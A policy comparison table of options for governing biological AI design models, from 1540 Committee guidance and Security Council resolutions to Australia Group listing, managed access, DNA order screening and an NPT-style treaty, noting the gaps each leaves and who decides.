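| Guidance on "related materials" | Doubt about whether listed software and weights count | Unlisted models | The 1540 Committee by consensus, or each government for itself |
| Amended or new Council resolution | Lack of a specific duty to control unlisted models, if the text says so | Models already public, and countries that do not enforce the duty | The Security Council, with nine votes and no veto |
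| Australia Group entry for models or data | No list entry for private, high-risk biological models | Published models, and general models that users adapt | Australia Group members by consensus, then national governments |
| Managed access | Unknown users of hosted tools | Open-weight copies, stolen weights and rebuilt models | Developers and hosts, or governments by law |
| DNA order screening | Unchecked step from a digital design to a physical organism or toxin | Short fragments, unfamiliar sequences, older machines and chemicals made without DNA | National legislatures and funding agencies; suppliers where screening is voluntary |
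| Treaty modelled on the NPT | Uncontrolled training of very large models, if it covers chips | Most biological design tools, and countries that stay out | Each country that ratifies, especially those that make chips |
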